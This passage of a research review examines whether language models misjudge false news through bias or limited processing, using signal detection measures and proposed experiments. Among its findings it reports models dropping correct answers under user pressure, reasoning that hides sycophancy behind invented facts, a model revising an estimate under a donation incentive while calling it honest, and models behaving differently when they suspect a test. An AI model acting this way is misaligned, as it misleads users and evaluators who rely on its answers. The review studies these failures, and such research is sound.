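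Taking a majority vote among several answers removes some random error but makes a systematic error more consistent. Suppose a model answers a question five times. If it is right 60% of the time on each attempt, the majority will be right 68% of the time, because random slips partly cancel out. If something in the question draws it to the wrong answer and it is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right 16% of the time.

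### More thinking about false news

Few experiments have varied how much a model reasons about misinformation itself, and their results are mixed. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on four collections of true and false news. The model's average score was 81.5 when it answered directly and 78.2 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

These scores combine accuracy with F1, a measure that balances how many false items a model catches against how many of the items it flags are actually false. The published scores are enough to work out how many items of each kind the model judged correctly, and the table gives these counts as percentages of all the items in each collection.

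| Collection | False items caught, direct | False items caught, step by step | True items accepted, direct | True items accepted, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ | 24 | 17 | 45 | 48 |
| PolitiFact++ | 24 | 23 | 64 | 66 |
| MultiDis | 24 | 22 | 66 | 67 |
| EUDisinfo | 27 | 17 | 57 | 62 |

In all four collections, reasoning led DeepSeek to accept more of the true news and catch less of the false, shifting its response bias towards "true" slightly in two collections and a good deal in the others. By contrast, people given more time to think about headlines came to doubt the false ones. Perhaps a model that has to write about a plausible story produces reasons to accept it, but the scores alone can't establish this.

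The same study tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, at high reasoning effort. The model averaged only 61.1, and on GossipCop++ it accepted at most a third of the genuine stories. Much of this gap comes from differences between the models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning effort. But the result shows that a model can reason at length and lean heavily towards "false" instead.

When its output limit is too short, a model may give no answer instead of a wrong one. *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake-news detection, first limited every model's output to 128 tokens. Models that reason at length seemed to fail almost completely, because the limit cut off their reasoning before they gave a verdict. With 1,024 tokens, gpt-oss-120b reached an average accuracy of 72.1%. The short limit is the nearest equivalent to a deadline in these experiments, but a hurried person usually gives some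 answer, often a slightly worse one. A researcher who counts a model's missing answers as wrong could mistake them for poor judgement.

In other cases reasoning seems to have made little difference because the models lacked the facts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Reasoning models did little better than the same companies' standard models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on F1 averaged over the six ratings.

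Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised this score to as much as 0.90. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that the main limit was access to the right information, not how models reason over it. The comparison slightly overstates the importance of access, because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, which a model could copy to score well. The six ratings also require fine distinctions, such as between "false" and "mostly false", that partly reflect PolitiFact's house style.

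Reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on the same trivia questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning corrected some wrong answers, but it also replaced correct answers with wrong ones in what the study calls a non-negligible share of cases. Average accuracy may therefore barely change even when reasoning changes many answers in both directions.

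Sometimes a model reasons carefully about the wrong question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested whether ten models could confirm that a speaker holds a stated belief. If someone says they believe that Iceland pays immigrants to marry, the right answer to "Do I believe this?" is yes, whether or not the claim is true. When models checked the facts in their reasoning, they answered correctly for 25.1% of false beliefs, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. Harder prompts might cause both the fact-checking and the errors, so the study also changed the instructions. Requiring fact-checking lowered accuracy on false beliefs, and forbidding it improved every model's accuracy in the basic version of the test. A model could make the same mistake when a moderator asks it what a post asserts.

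### Reasoning under pressure to agree

The second prediction is more likely to hold for sycophancy, because a user's opinion supplies a conclusion for the reasoning to defend. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 3,000 questions with correct answers. Some prompts added a wrong suggestion, either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The models answered each prompt once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. The table shows how often four of the models gave up a correct answer for the wrong one suggested.

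| Model | User, direct | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models keep to correct answers, often by a wide margin. So more processing does reduce sycophancy considerably, even though a lack of capacity probably doesn't cause it. A model that works out the answer can weigh that answer against the user's suggestion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, gave in to users about twice as often when it reasoned.

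When reasoning led a model towards the suggested answer, the text often contained errors that favoured that answer, such as miscalculations, contradictions or invented facts. On questions with no correct answer, such as moral dilemmas, the reasoning tended to leave out opposing arguments. The length, vocabulary and tone of the text hardly changed. Feng and colleagues describe this as reasoning that masks sycophancy. Users may find such an argument more convincing than simple agreement, even though it is no better supported.

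These models are now old, and the protection has limits in newer ones. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested models on self-contradictory mathematics problems, which have no solution. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, accepted 36% of them. In the hotel review experiment, Jittham found that reasoning models moved towards the user's view under pressure as much as other models did. Both results may depend on how reliable the model's first answer is. Feng and colleagues found that models gave way more often when their original answer was wrong, and that reasoning protected correct answers better than incorrect ones. Models do little better than chance on hotel reviews, so reasoning has few reliable answers to protect.

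### Models that play partisans

Motivated reasoning favours a conclusion because it suits the reasoner's identity or goals. Giving people a little more time to think about a headline did not make them more partisan, though habitually reflective people may be slightly more so. Language models have no party loyalty of their own, so some researchers assign them a party in the prompt.

For *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2026), Dash, Reymond and colleagues told eight models to answer as one of eight kinds of person, defined by political and demographic traits. The models then judged which headlines were true and interpreted figures from scientific studies, including some on gun control. Both tasks came from studies of people. In a typical gun control problem, a table shows how many cities with and without a handgun ban saw crime rise or fall. The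 reader has to compare proportions, and the largest number in the table often points to the wrong conclusion.

Models given a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than models without one. The effect was much larger for the gun control data, which models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. For example, a model that got 40% of problems right when the answer didn't suit its persona would get 76% right when it did. Both percentages are the largest effects that Dash and colleagues found, so the typical effect is smaller. Prompts intended to remove the bias mostly failed.

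The result on headlines alone doesn't demonstrate motivated reasoning, because a persona can lower performance on tasks that have nothing to do with identity. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models scored 33% lower on average across a range of reasoning tests when they played a physically disabled person than when they played an able-bodied one. They seem to have acted out a stereotype of what a disabled person could do. A persona might make a model worse at judging headlines for a similar reason, whichever side the headlines favour.

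The gun control result is better evidence, because accuracy depended on whether the answer suited the persona. But a persona is an instruction to imitate someone. If a user tells a model to answer as a conservative and it interprets the table as a conservative might be expected to, it has followed the instruction, which doesn't show that the model itself is biased. This would also explain why the corrective prompts failed, since a model can't easily follow instructions to be both partisan and impartial.

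The model's imitation of a person may also be inaccurate. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) point out in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* that a persona gives the model an identity label but no lived experience. They asked four models how people of different races, ages and sexes would feel about 600 true and false headlines. The answers for Black and White personas differed reliably in 84 comparisons, and in 82 of these the models gave the Black personas the more negative emotions for the same headlines. Models given partisan personas could similarly exaggerate how partisans reason.

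Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four political studies without assigning the models personas. The studies had 8,558 human participants in total. In one study, people who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position on an energy law. If models reasoned as people do, the conditions that raised or lowered support among people should have done the same in models.

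The models mostly didn't reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the conditions come in the same order for people and models and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate, only three were reliably positive, and the highest was 0.53. Asking some of the models to give reasons didn't produce a human pattern, and neither did adding demographic personas in one of the studies.

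This is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning than it may seem. Asking a model to justify its party loyalty is unlikely to motivate its reasoning if it has no such loyalty. Models often gave no opinion on contested policies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so too often to allow any comparison. The studies also measured support for policies, which can't be true or false, so they don't show how the models would judge the truth of partisan headlines.

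Together, the two studies suggest that models can reason in a partisan way on request but don't reliably do so by themselves. Pate and colleagues note that many models lean left in their opinions, which might still affect their verdicts on news. Testing this would require comparing c for headlines that favour each side, with no persona in the prompt. For someone who relies on a model's verdicts, though, role-play can do the same harm as a bias. A chatbot that a company or user has given a partisan persona may misread evidence for people who only wanted to know what it showed.

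### Whether the verdict comes before the reasons

If reasoning defends an answer the model has already settled on, signs of that answer should appear before the reasoning begins. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for such signs in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint and then with a hint towards each possible answer in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a label hidden in the formatting of the question.

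Mirtaheri and Belkin call a model's reasoning motivated if the model switches to the hinted answer. A model that keeps a different answer has resisted the hint, and one that would have chosen the hinted answer anyway merely agrees with it. The researchers excluded cases in which the model mentioned the hint, so the remaining reasoning presented the answer as the model's own work.

They then trained a small program, called a probe, to recognise motivated cases from the model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe ranked a motivated case above one that was not motivated 65% to 82% of the time, where 50% is chance. At separating motivated answers from mere agreement, this early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the full written reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, and clearly better for two of the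 models. The model's internal activity was therefore a better guide to why it chose its answer than its written reasoning.

In one example, Mirtaheri and Belkin tracked the hint through Qwen3-8B's reasoning. A probe could identify the hinted answer with 99% accuracy at the start and 95% near the end, but in between its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model seems to have stopped using the hint while it reasoned, then returned to it when it answered.

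The early signal doesn't prove that the model's answer was already fixed. Models are easier to sway on questions that are hard for them, so a probe that only detected hard questions would also predict many of the switches. The word "motivated" also overstates the result, because no identity or goal was involved. Following an expert's hint may be sensible when the model can't answer the question itself, and the fault is then that it doesn't mention the expert.

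A score of 65% to 82% also means that the reasoning itself could still affect the answer. When Feng and colleagues tracked Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models through their written reasoning, the leaning towards the user's answer changed in many cases, sometimes disappearing and sometimes growing. They concluded that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed at the start. The two findings are compatible if the hint biases the model at first and its reasoning can then overcome or strengthen that bias. When reasoning did overcome it, the text rarely contained an explicit correction, so a reader often couldn't have told from the text that anything had changed.

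## Tests that would separate bias from limited resources

Most experiments so far change one thing at a time, such as the amount of text, the apparent source of a claim, or the length of the reasoning. To tell a biased judgement from one made with too little processing, researchers have to change several of these together and see how their effects combine. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) did this for causal judgements.

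### A close existing design

Dettki and colleagues put 11 questions to more than 20 models and compared the answers with those of 48 students at New York University. Each question was about two independent causes of the same effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society. The model had to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the effect or one of the causes was, given information about the others.

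Some of the questions test a pattern called explaining away. A wet street makes it more likely that it rained. If you then learn that a pipe burst, rain becomes less likely again, because the pipe already accounts for the water. Fact-checkers reason the same way when they discover that ten outlets copied one report. The copying explains why the story appears in so many places, so its spread is weaker evidence that it is true.

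On a day when the street is wet, rain is more likely if the pipe is sound than if it has burst. Dettki and colleagues measured explaining away as the difference between these two probabilities. It was only about 0.1 for the students and much larger for most models. People also tend to treat independent causes as connected, as if a burst pipe made rain more likely. Most models showed neither this bias nor the students' weak explaining away, the two human biases in the study.

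Each model answered under eight conditions. The story used either familiar names or random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", the prompt either included irrelevant sentences or didn't, and the model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. Irrelevant sentences weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. They also made models more likely to treat the two causes as connected, though models still did this less than people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across the conditions.

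Both effects of clutter moved models towards the human pattern. Clean prompts would have removed much of the resemblance, but a researcher who used only cluttered prompts and direct answers might have concluded that some of these models had learned human biases from human text.

The study contains no misinformation, so it doesn't settle whether bias or overload causes models to misjudge false claims. It also has no correct numerical answers, because the stories don't state how common the causes are. Suppose it rains on one day in ten, and rain or a burst pipe always wets the street. If nothing else can wet it, the probability of rain on a wet day is 1 when the pipe is sound and 0.1 when it has burst, a difference of 0.9. If something else, such as street cleaning, wets the street on 30% of days, the probability with a sound pipe falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.27 and the difference to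 0.17. Someone who allows for causes that the story leaves out could therefore explain away only weakly without making a mistake. Dettki and colleagues found that people allowed for such causes more than most models did.

They had no human answers for the cluttered or meaningless versions, so the study can't show whether clutter affects people in the same way.

### Claims that the model can judge

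A test for misinformation could keep this crossed design and replace the causal questions with claims that are definitely true or false. The claims should come in matched pairs, such as "Iceland has more men than women", which is true, and "Iceland has more women than men", which is false. Both sentences have the same subject, length and style, so a model can't use these features to tell which one is true.

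Reversing a comparison is a safer way to write false claims for a test than adding "not" to a true sentence. If most of the false claims contained "not", trouble with negation could be mistaken for trouble recognising misinformation. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports that several pretrained models answered poorly when asked whether plain and negated statements were true, although a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from their internal activity which were true.

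The model must also know the relevant facts, or its errors may come from ignorance. Researchers can check this by asking the model about each claim in isolation several times, with ample room to reason, and keeping the pairs whose claims it usually judges correctly. Some pairs will pass by luck, so the experiment's baseline needs new answers rather than the ones used to select the pairs.

Claims that are too easy cause a different problem. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the models' hit rates were close to 100%. With H near its maximum, d′ and c both depended only on F, so neither could distinguish better discrimination from a different response bias. Cues may also have no effect on how models judge very easy claims. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that anchors had no effect on gpt-oss-120b's typical answers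 to general knowledge questions. When the questions concerned invented quantities, the model essentially repeated the anchor, but this is hard to call a bias because the anchor was the only information it had. The best claims are ones the model gets right when it works them out but sometimes gets wrong when it answers quickly.

The model should give a confidence rating as well as a verdict. In Laubrock's pilot work, four commercial models judged whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. None of them identified more than 16% of the AI messages with any prompt, so their verdicts made them look almost incapable of the task. But a strong response bias had hidden a real ability in Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence ratings ranked an AI message as more AI-like than a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt.

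Researchers sometimes use the probability that a model assigns to an answer as a measure of the model's confidence that the answer is true. This is risky because a wrong answer can also be probable if it is fluent. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that the fluency of models' own mistakes masked a real signal of correctness.

### Crossing load, a label and reasoning effort

In the low-load condition, the model sees the claim by itself. In the high-load condition, the same claim appears in the middle of a long thread of posts that neither support nor contradict it. This follows CogLoadBench, which changes how a problem is presented but not the problem itself. A secondary task could also create load, but only if it interferes with the model's performance. On the mathematics and contextual problems of Gupta and colleagues, counting and arithmetic harmed performance more than remembering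 words did.

The biasing cue could be a label such as "posted by a doctor", used in place of a neutral label of the same length. The label should be assigned at random, so that it appears about equally often on true and false claims and doesn't indicate which are true. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) used a similar method, randomising whether the source agreed with the correct answer. Each claim should also appear under both labels, in separate conversations, so that differences between claims can't affect the result.

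However, nothing in the prompt indicates that the labels are random, and outside the experiment doctors are often worth listening to. One version of the prompt should therefore include a statement that a coin toss decided the labels. If the labels still change the model's verdicts, the model is making an error.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an irrelevant cue shifts models' estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Reversing the rule shows how much the donation shifts the estimate. In one example, an estimate above 40 million would have sent the money to the bad cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million spots and revised its figure until it reached 36 million,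 while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. A researcher could test how models judge misinformation in the same way, by making the donation depend on whether the model rates a headline as true or false.

The third factor is reasoning effort, which researchers should measure by the number of tokens the model generates, because limits set in a prompt are a poor guide. People would judge the same claims under the same labels, with a deadline instead of a limit on reasoning. People are harder to screen than models, which can start each conversation afresh, because they remember claims they have already judged and this can change their later answers. Researchers could choose the claims using a separate group of people, or check each participant's knowledge afterwards.

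A seven-second deadline is not equivalent to a 100-token limit, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly. The pattern of effects can be compared, such as whether pressure changes d′ but not c in both people and models.

### What each cause would do to the scores

Suppose the model accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones when it answers quickly, with no load and a neutral label. The table shows what might happen when the researcher adds either the load or the doctor's label.

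| Condition | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.30 | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Overload | 0.70 | 0.40 | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Doctor's label | 0.90 | 0.46 | 72% | 1.38 | −0.59 |

Overload lowers d′, which measures how well the model tells true from false, but hardly changes c, which measures its bias towards answering "true" or "false". The label barely changes d′ but moves c well towards "true". The model accepts more falsehoods in the labelled condition than in the overloaded one (46% against 40%), although its overall accuracy is higher with the label. Neither accuracy nor the number of accepted falsehoods is enough to identify the cause.

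Another test is to raise the reasoning effort. If the load left the model with too few steps, more reasoning should bring d′ back towards 1.37. If the label creates a bias that doesn't depend on effort, c should stay near −0.59. But some biases shrink with reasoning, as sycophancy did in most of the models Feng and colleagues tested, so a recovery in c wouldn't show that overload caused the original error.

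A biasing cue can also lower d′, so a fall in d′ does not by itself show that limited resources are the cause. In the human part of *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the framing of a claim affected people's answers to false claims (p = 0.038) but not reliably to true ones (p = 0.23). These p-values are weak evidence that the two effects differ. Nahar and colleagues found a clearer case, in which a human label raised people's ratings of fallacious comments and left their ratings of sound ones much the same. If the doctor's label raised F to 0.46 and left H at 0.80, d′ would fall to 0.94 and c would move to −0.37. A researcher would then have to compare the doctor's label with the neutral one to show that its meaning, and not the extra words, caused the fall in d′.

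The experiment also needs enough claims to detect these changes. If each judgement is independent, the drop in d′ from 1.37 to 0.78 is only about 2.2 times its standard error with 100 true and 100 false claims per condition, and about 3.1 times with 200 of each. The shift in c is easier to detect, at about three times its standard error with 100 of each.

### Plausible and implausible claims

Some biases, such as relying too heavily on plausibility, push judgements of different claims in different directions. If the researcher analyses all the claims together, the resulting errors can look like the effect of overload.

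Suppose half of the claims are plausible and half implausible, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. At baseline, the model has an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.30 in both halves. Then something makes the model rely more on plausibility.

| Claims | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.38 | −1.19 |
| Implausible | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.38 | +0.87 |
| All together | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.84 | −0.10 |

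Within each half, the model discriminates as well as it did before. But when the halves are pooled, d′ appears to drop from 1.37 to 0.84 and c hardly moves, which is almost the same result as the overload in the previous table. This apparent drop occurs because pooling treats two different cut-offs as one inconsistent cut-off.

Partisan bias can have the same effect. Researchers therefore need to decide before the experiment which groups of claims a bias might treat differently. People unconnected with the study should rate the plausibility of the claims, because sorting them by the model's own verdicts would itself make the two groups differ in c.

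### Labels that deserve some trust

Some conditions should also use informative labels and state their reliability in the prompt, because a model that ignored every label would judge news poorly.

Signal detection theory predicts how far such a label should move the judge. In the standard model, with two bell curves of equal width, the cut-off that corresponds to odds of L to 1 in favour of truth shifts c by

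−ln(L) / d′

Suppose the source is right 80% of the time, so its endorsement is worth odds of 4 to 1. For a judge with a d′ of 1.37, c should move by −(ln 4)/1.37, or about −1.0. A smaller shift means the judge trusts the source too little, and a larger shift means it trusts the source too much. The random label should not move c, but in the example it moves c by −0.43.

Laubrock made a similar comparison by telling models what proportion of texts came from each kind of author. The pretrained models adjusted their answers less than the stated proportion justified, while most of the finished models adjusted theirs too much. Later training may therefore make a model give too much weight to information in the prompt about a source.

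In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested labels naming sources that really differ in reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a news site had given a different figure. The 132 sites varied in reliability and popularity. Models changed their answers almost as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

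A model could fail in this way because it misjudges the sites or because it doesn't use its judgements of them. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before reconsidering their answers. The ratings correlated moderately with published ones (0.41). The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published ones. Both failures therefore contributed. The 0.46 may overstate how much models normally use such judgements, because rating a site first may make a model's later answer more consistent with that rating.

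The researchers paired figures with sites regardless of the sites' reliability, so favouring the more reliable sites wouldn't have made the models more accurate in this experiment. But the models had no way to detect this, and ignoring reliability is still a flaw because it would make them less accurate on the real internet.

### When load strengthens a bias

Bias and overload can also work together. Someone in a hurry may rely on a label that they would otherwise have checked. Pilli and Nallur (2026) found such an interaction in people in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. A chatbot gave 1,648 participants choices such as how to divide a budget. Before each choice, some participants answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others compared several items, such as musicians, that the chatbot described only in relation to each other.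 For example, one musician might have the same pay as the third and two stars fewer than the first.

The harder conversation made people more inclined to keep the current arrangement and more easily swayed by how a choice was framed, though not in every problem. In the 2022 experiment on headlines, however, a time limit didn't change people's partisan lean. The effect of one kind of load on one bias may therefore not apply to other biases or other kinds of load.

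Pilli and Nallur then asked models to predict what each participant would choose, and the predictions showed the same interaction. This suggests that models have learned how mental effort affects people's choices. It doesn't show that load has this effect on the models themselves. Telling a model that it is tired or in a hurry is therefore a poor way to create load, because the model may only be imitating a tired or hurried person.

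Measuring an interaction requires testing all four combinations of load and label. Suppose that, under load, the doctor's label raises H from 0.70 to 0.88 and F from 0.40 to 0.66. Then c moves from −0.14 to −0.79, a shift of −0.66 before rounding, compared with −0.43 without the load. Load appears to make the model rely more on the doctor's label.

But d′ is also lower under load, and by the formula above, the same trust in a label then produces a larger shift in c, because a judge who is worse at telling true from false has less evidence to weigh against the label. Comparing c × d′ with and without the label shows how much weight the judge gives it. In this example, the model treats the label as worth odds of about 1.8 to 1 without load and about 1.6 to 1 under load, so its trust in doctors has not increased. The shift in c under load would have to reach nearly −0.8 to show an increase.

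The larger shift is still harmful, since the overloaded model accepts 66% of the false claims that carry the label. But the remedy would be to reduce the load rather than change the weight the model gives to doctors.

### Looking inside the model

Internal measurements could show where the judgement goes wrong. A researcher could train a probe to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity at baseline, then apply it under load and with the label. If the probe fails under load, the model probably never worked out whether the claim was true. If the probe still succeeds but the answers get worse, the information was present and the model didn't use it.

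Laubrock found this second pattern in judgements of who had written a text. Probes distinguished human from AI texts well, but the models' answers distinguished them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order. A response bias can't explain a reversed order, because moving the cut-off affects both kinds of text alike. The error must have arisen between the internal representation and the answer. Earlier work on sycophancy likewise suggests that a model can represent a user's statement as false and still agree with it.

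A successful probe doesn't prove that the model could have used the information the probe found. In Laubrock's study, a program that only counted words and short phrases could also tell the texts apart, so the probes may have detected superficial differences that the model never connected with authorship.

Altering a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence if the researcher includes the right comparisons, such as a shift of the same size in a random direction. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, shifting the activity along directions linked to seven biases recovered 7–20% of the answers that the cues had changed, while random shifts recovered less than 5%.

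Another test is to report results for true and false items separately. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes how a push along a "truth" direction can make a model answer correctly more often when one answer is right and less often when the other is. This changes the model's response bias, not how well it discriminates between true and false items, but a test containing only the kind of item that improved would make it look like a gain in honesty.

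### Memorised items and suspected tests

Memorised material can hide a bias or produce answers that look like one. Bose's experiments vary two things to separate memory from bias. Each task appears either in its textbook form or with new content of the same structure, and the prompt either names the experiment or describes the task as routine.

One task came from Asch's study of conformity, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. When the prompt described the task as routine, gpt-oss-120b never gave the actors' wrong answer. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model gave it 83% of the time with the classic lines and 39% with invented symbols. Naming the experiment may simply have cued the model to give that kind of answer.

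Llama 3.3 70B showed signs of having memorised the original experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as someone who values group harmony, the model conformed 46% of the time with the classic lines but only 4% of the time with new material. A test that used only the classic lines would have suggested a substantial bias.

A misinformation test would therefore include newly written claims as well as familiar ones and compare the label's effect on each. The new claims can still concern facts the model knows. For example, one could compare two countries' populations, provided that comparison has not appeared in a headline.

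*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. An obvious test could therefore miss a bias that users would encounter. Researchers can place the judgement inside an ordinary request, such as summarising a thread for a newsletter, and run the same claims with and without obvious signs of an evaluation. If c differs between the two versions, the more natural one is the better guide to bias in ordinary use.

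Asking a model whether a claim is credible can change what it does next. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices about matters such as payments and schedule changes, then asked them to act on the notices with simulated tools. The models carried out the harmful action 15 percentage points more often when they had not first been asked to rate the notice's credibility. An experiment that asks "true or false?" before every decision may therefore underestimate how often models would otherwise act on false claims.

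### Does reducing a bias improve detection?

If a bias causes a model to misjudge false claims, reducing the bias should improve the model's judgement. An intervention can test this more directly than any comparison of error patterns, but only if the researcher measures d′, c and the bias itself before and after the intervention.

Warnings illustrate the difficulty. Kanaan and colleagues had models rate the credibility of genuine and AI-written items after reading various messages, including warnings and examples of misleading text. Most of the messages changed response bias more than discrimination. On Llama 3.1 8B, even an unrelated message shifted c by about 0.3 and left discrimination almost unchanged. Without that control, a researcher might have credited any similar shift to the content of a warning. (These results concern the ability to tell AI-written from genuine items. An audit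 of 150 of the AI-written ones found none that was clearly false.)

The notices in the same study were false by design, and a simple warning did improve discrimination in all five models' ratings. However, it made Gemini 3.6 Flash more reluctant to act without making it better at choosing when to act. With the warning, the model acted on 7% of the false notices instead of 29%, but it also carried out only 48% of the genuine requests instead of 89%. With actions counted as "true" answers, d′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43 and c moved from −0.34 to +0.76.

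Herranz-Celotti and Viviani (2026), in *LogicJitter*, tried to reduce biases through training. They wrote a program that generates logic games about arithmetic, networks of causes, artificial grammars and arrangements of objects, half of which contain errors. After each problem, randomly generated characters such as "a quaint crew" or "a woman from your region" comment on the solution, and the model has to decide whether one of them is correct. The characters are right or wrong at random, so trusting authorities or majorities doesn't help. The game then changes some of the facts and asks again, which should teach the model to revise its beliefs.

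They trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) and a version of Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) on three collections of true and false claims, with and without the games. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the "games added" rows, the training data included one game example for every two original examples. In the "games only" rows, the games replaced the original data.

| Model and training | Health claims | Wikipedia claims | News articles |
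|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no games | 31.4 | 55.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-2, games added | 31.4 | 61.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-2, games only | 37.1 | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2, no games | 60.7 | 50.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.2, games added | 42.6 | 50.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.2, games only | 31.4 | 50.2 | 38.2 |

The full set of games produced a clear gain in only two of the six comparisons and a large loss in one, although Herranz-Celotti and Viviani describe the improvement as consistent. Some partial versions did better. For instance, Llama reached 69.0% on health claims with games that included errors but not the characters or revisions. Adding the characters, which were meant to counter social biases, lowered this to 50.3%.

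Response bias could account for much of this. Only about 31% of the health claims are true, so a model would score about 31% by always answering "true" and about 69% by always answering "false". A score of 31.4% appears for both models and under several kinds of training, which suggests that they were giving the same answer every time. Llama's best score, 69.0%, is what it would get by always answering "false". Separate results for true and false claims would show whether the models were doing this, which the published accuracies can't.

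The large gain on news articles, from 54.9% to 75.4%, needs another explanation, because that collection is nearly balanced. Both the games and the misinformation tasks end with a true-or-false question, so the model may have benefited from practice with the format. Extra training text of any kind might have helped by making the model less dependent on quirks of the original data. Small models' results can also vary a good deal between training runs. Models trained only on the games did no better than guessing, though one might expect some benefit if better logic were the main cause. Above all, the study reports no measure of bias before and after training, so its results don't show whether a reduction in bias caused any of the improvement.

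A stronger version would train one copy of a model on the games and another on equally long games in the same format that don't penalise trust in authorities or majorities. Kanaan and colleagues' results show why the second copy matters. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse false notices and carry out genuine requests, and a control copy only to carry out genuine requests. On real attacks, the untrained model took the harmful action 78% of the time, the control copy 97% and the fully trained copy 27%. The full training seems to reduce harmful actions by about 50 percentage points compared with the untrained model, but by 70 compared with the control.

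The researcher should then test both copies on new claims of several kinds, because an intervention that seems to work on one collection could do harm on another. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, which improved its judgements of who had written newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its judgements on chat messages.

If the bias caused the errors, reducing it should improve accuracy mainly on the claims that trigger it. For example, reducing a model's bias towards believing doctors should make it accept fewer false claims labelled as coming from a doctor, while its verdicts on claims with a neutral label should stay about the same. An equal improvement on both would suggest a more general cause, such as practice with the task. Reducing a bias can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. Bertolazzi and colleagues removed most of the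 content effect from a model, and its accuracy on syllogisms rose by less than a percentage point.

### Reading the results

No single row below would be conclusive, and a model could show several of these patterns at once. The last column gives the main alternative explanation to rule out.

| Pattern | Most likely meaning | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Load lowers d′ and barely moves c; more reasoning restores d′ | Too little processing | The added text contained hints about the claim |
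| A random label moves c, with or without load, and more reasoning doesn't help | A bias that doesn't depend on resources | The model reasonably assumes that the label is informative |
| The label moves c at low reasoning effort but not at high effort | A shortcut that the model abandons when it works the answer out | Longer reasoning made the model suspect a test |
| Load increases the label's effect on c, and c × d′ confirms that the label gets more weight | Load strengthens the bias | The added text made the label more prominent |
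| Load increases the label's effect on c, but the label gets no more weight | Poorer discrimination, with the same bias as before | Too few claims to measure the weight accurately |
| Pooled d′ falls, but d′ is steady within plausible and within implausible claims, and c moves in opposite directions | Greater reliance on plausibility | The groups also differ in subject or familiarity |
| The label raises acceptance of false claims only | The label reduces scrutiny, so d′ falls without any overload | H was already too high to rise |
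| d′ is low even for single claims with ample reasoning | Missing knowledge | Confusing wording, or a bias so strong that it hides the ability |
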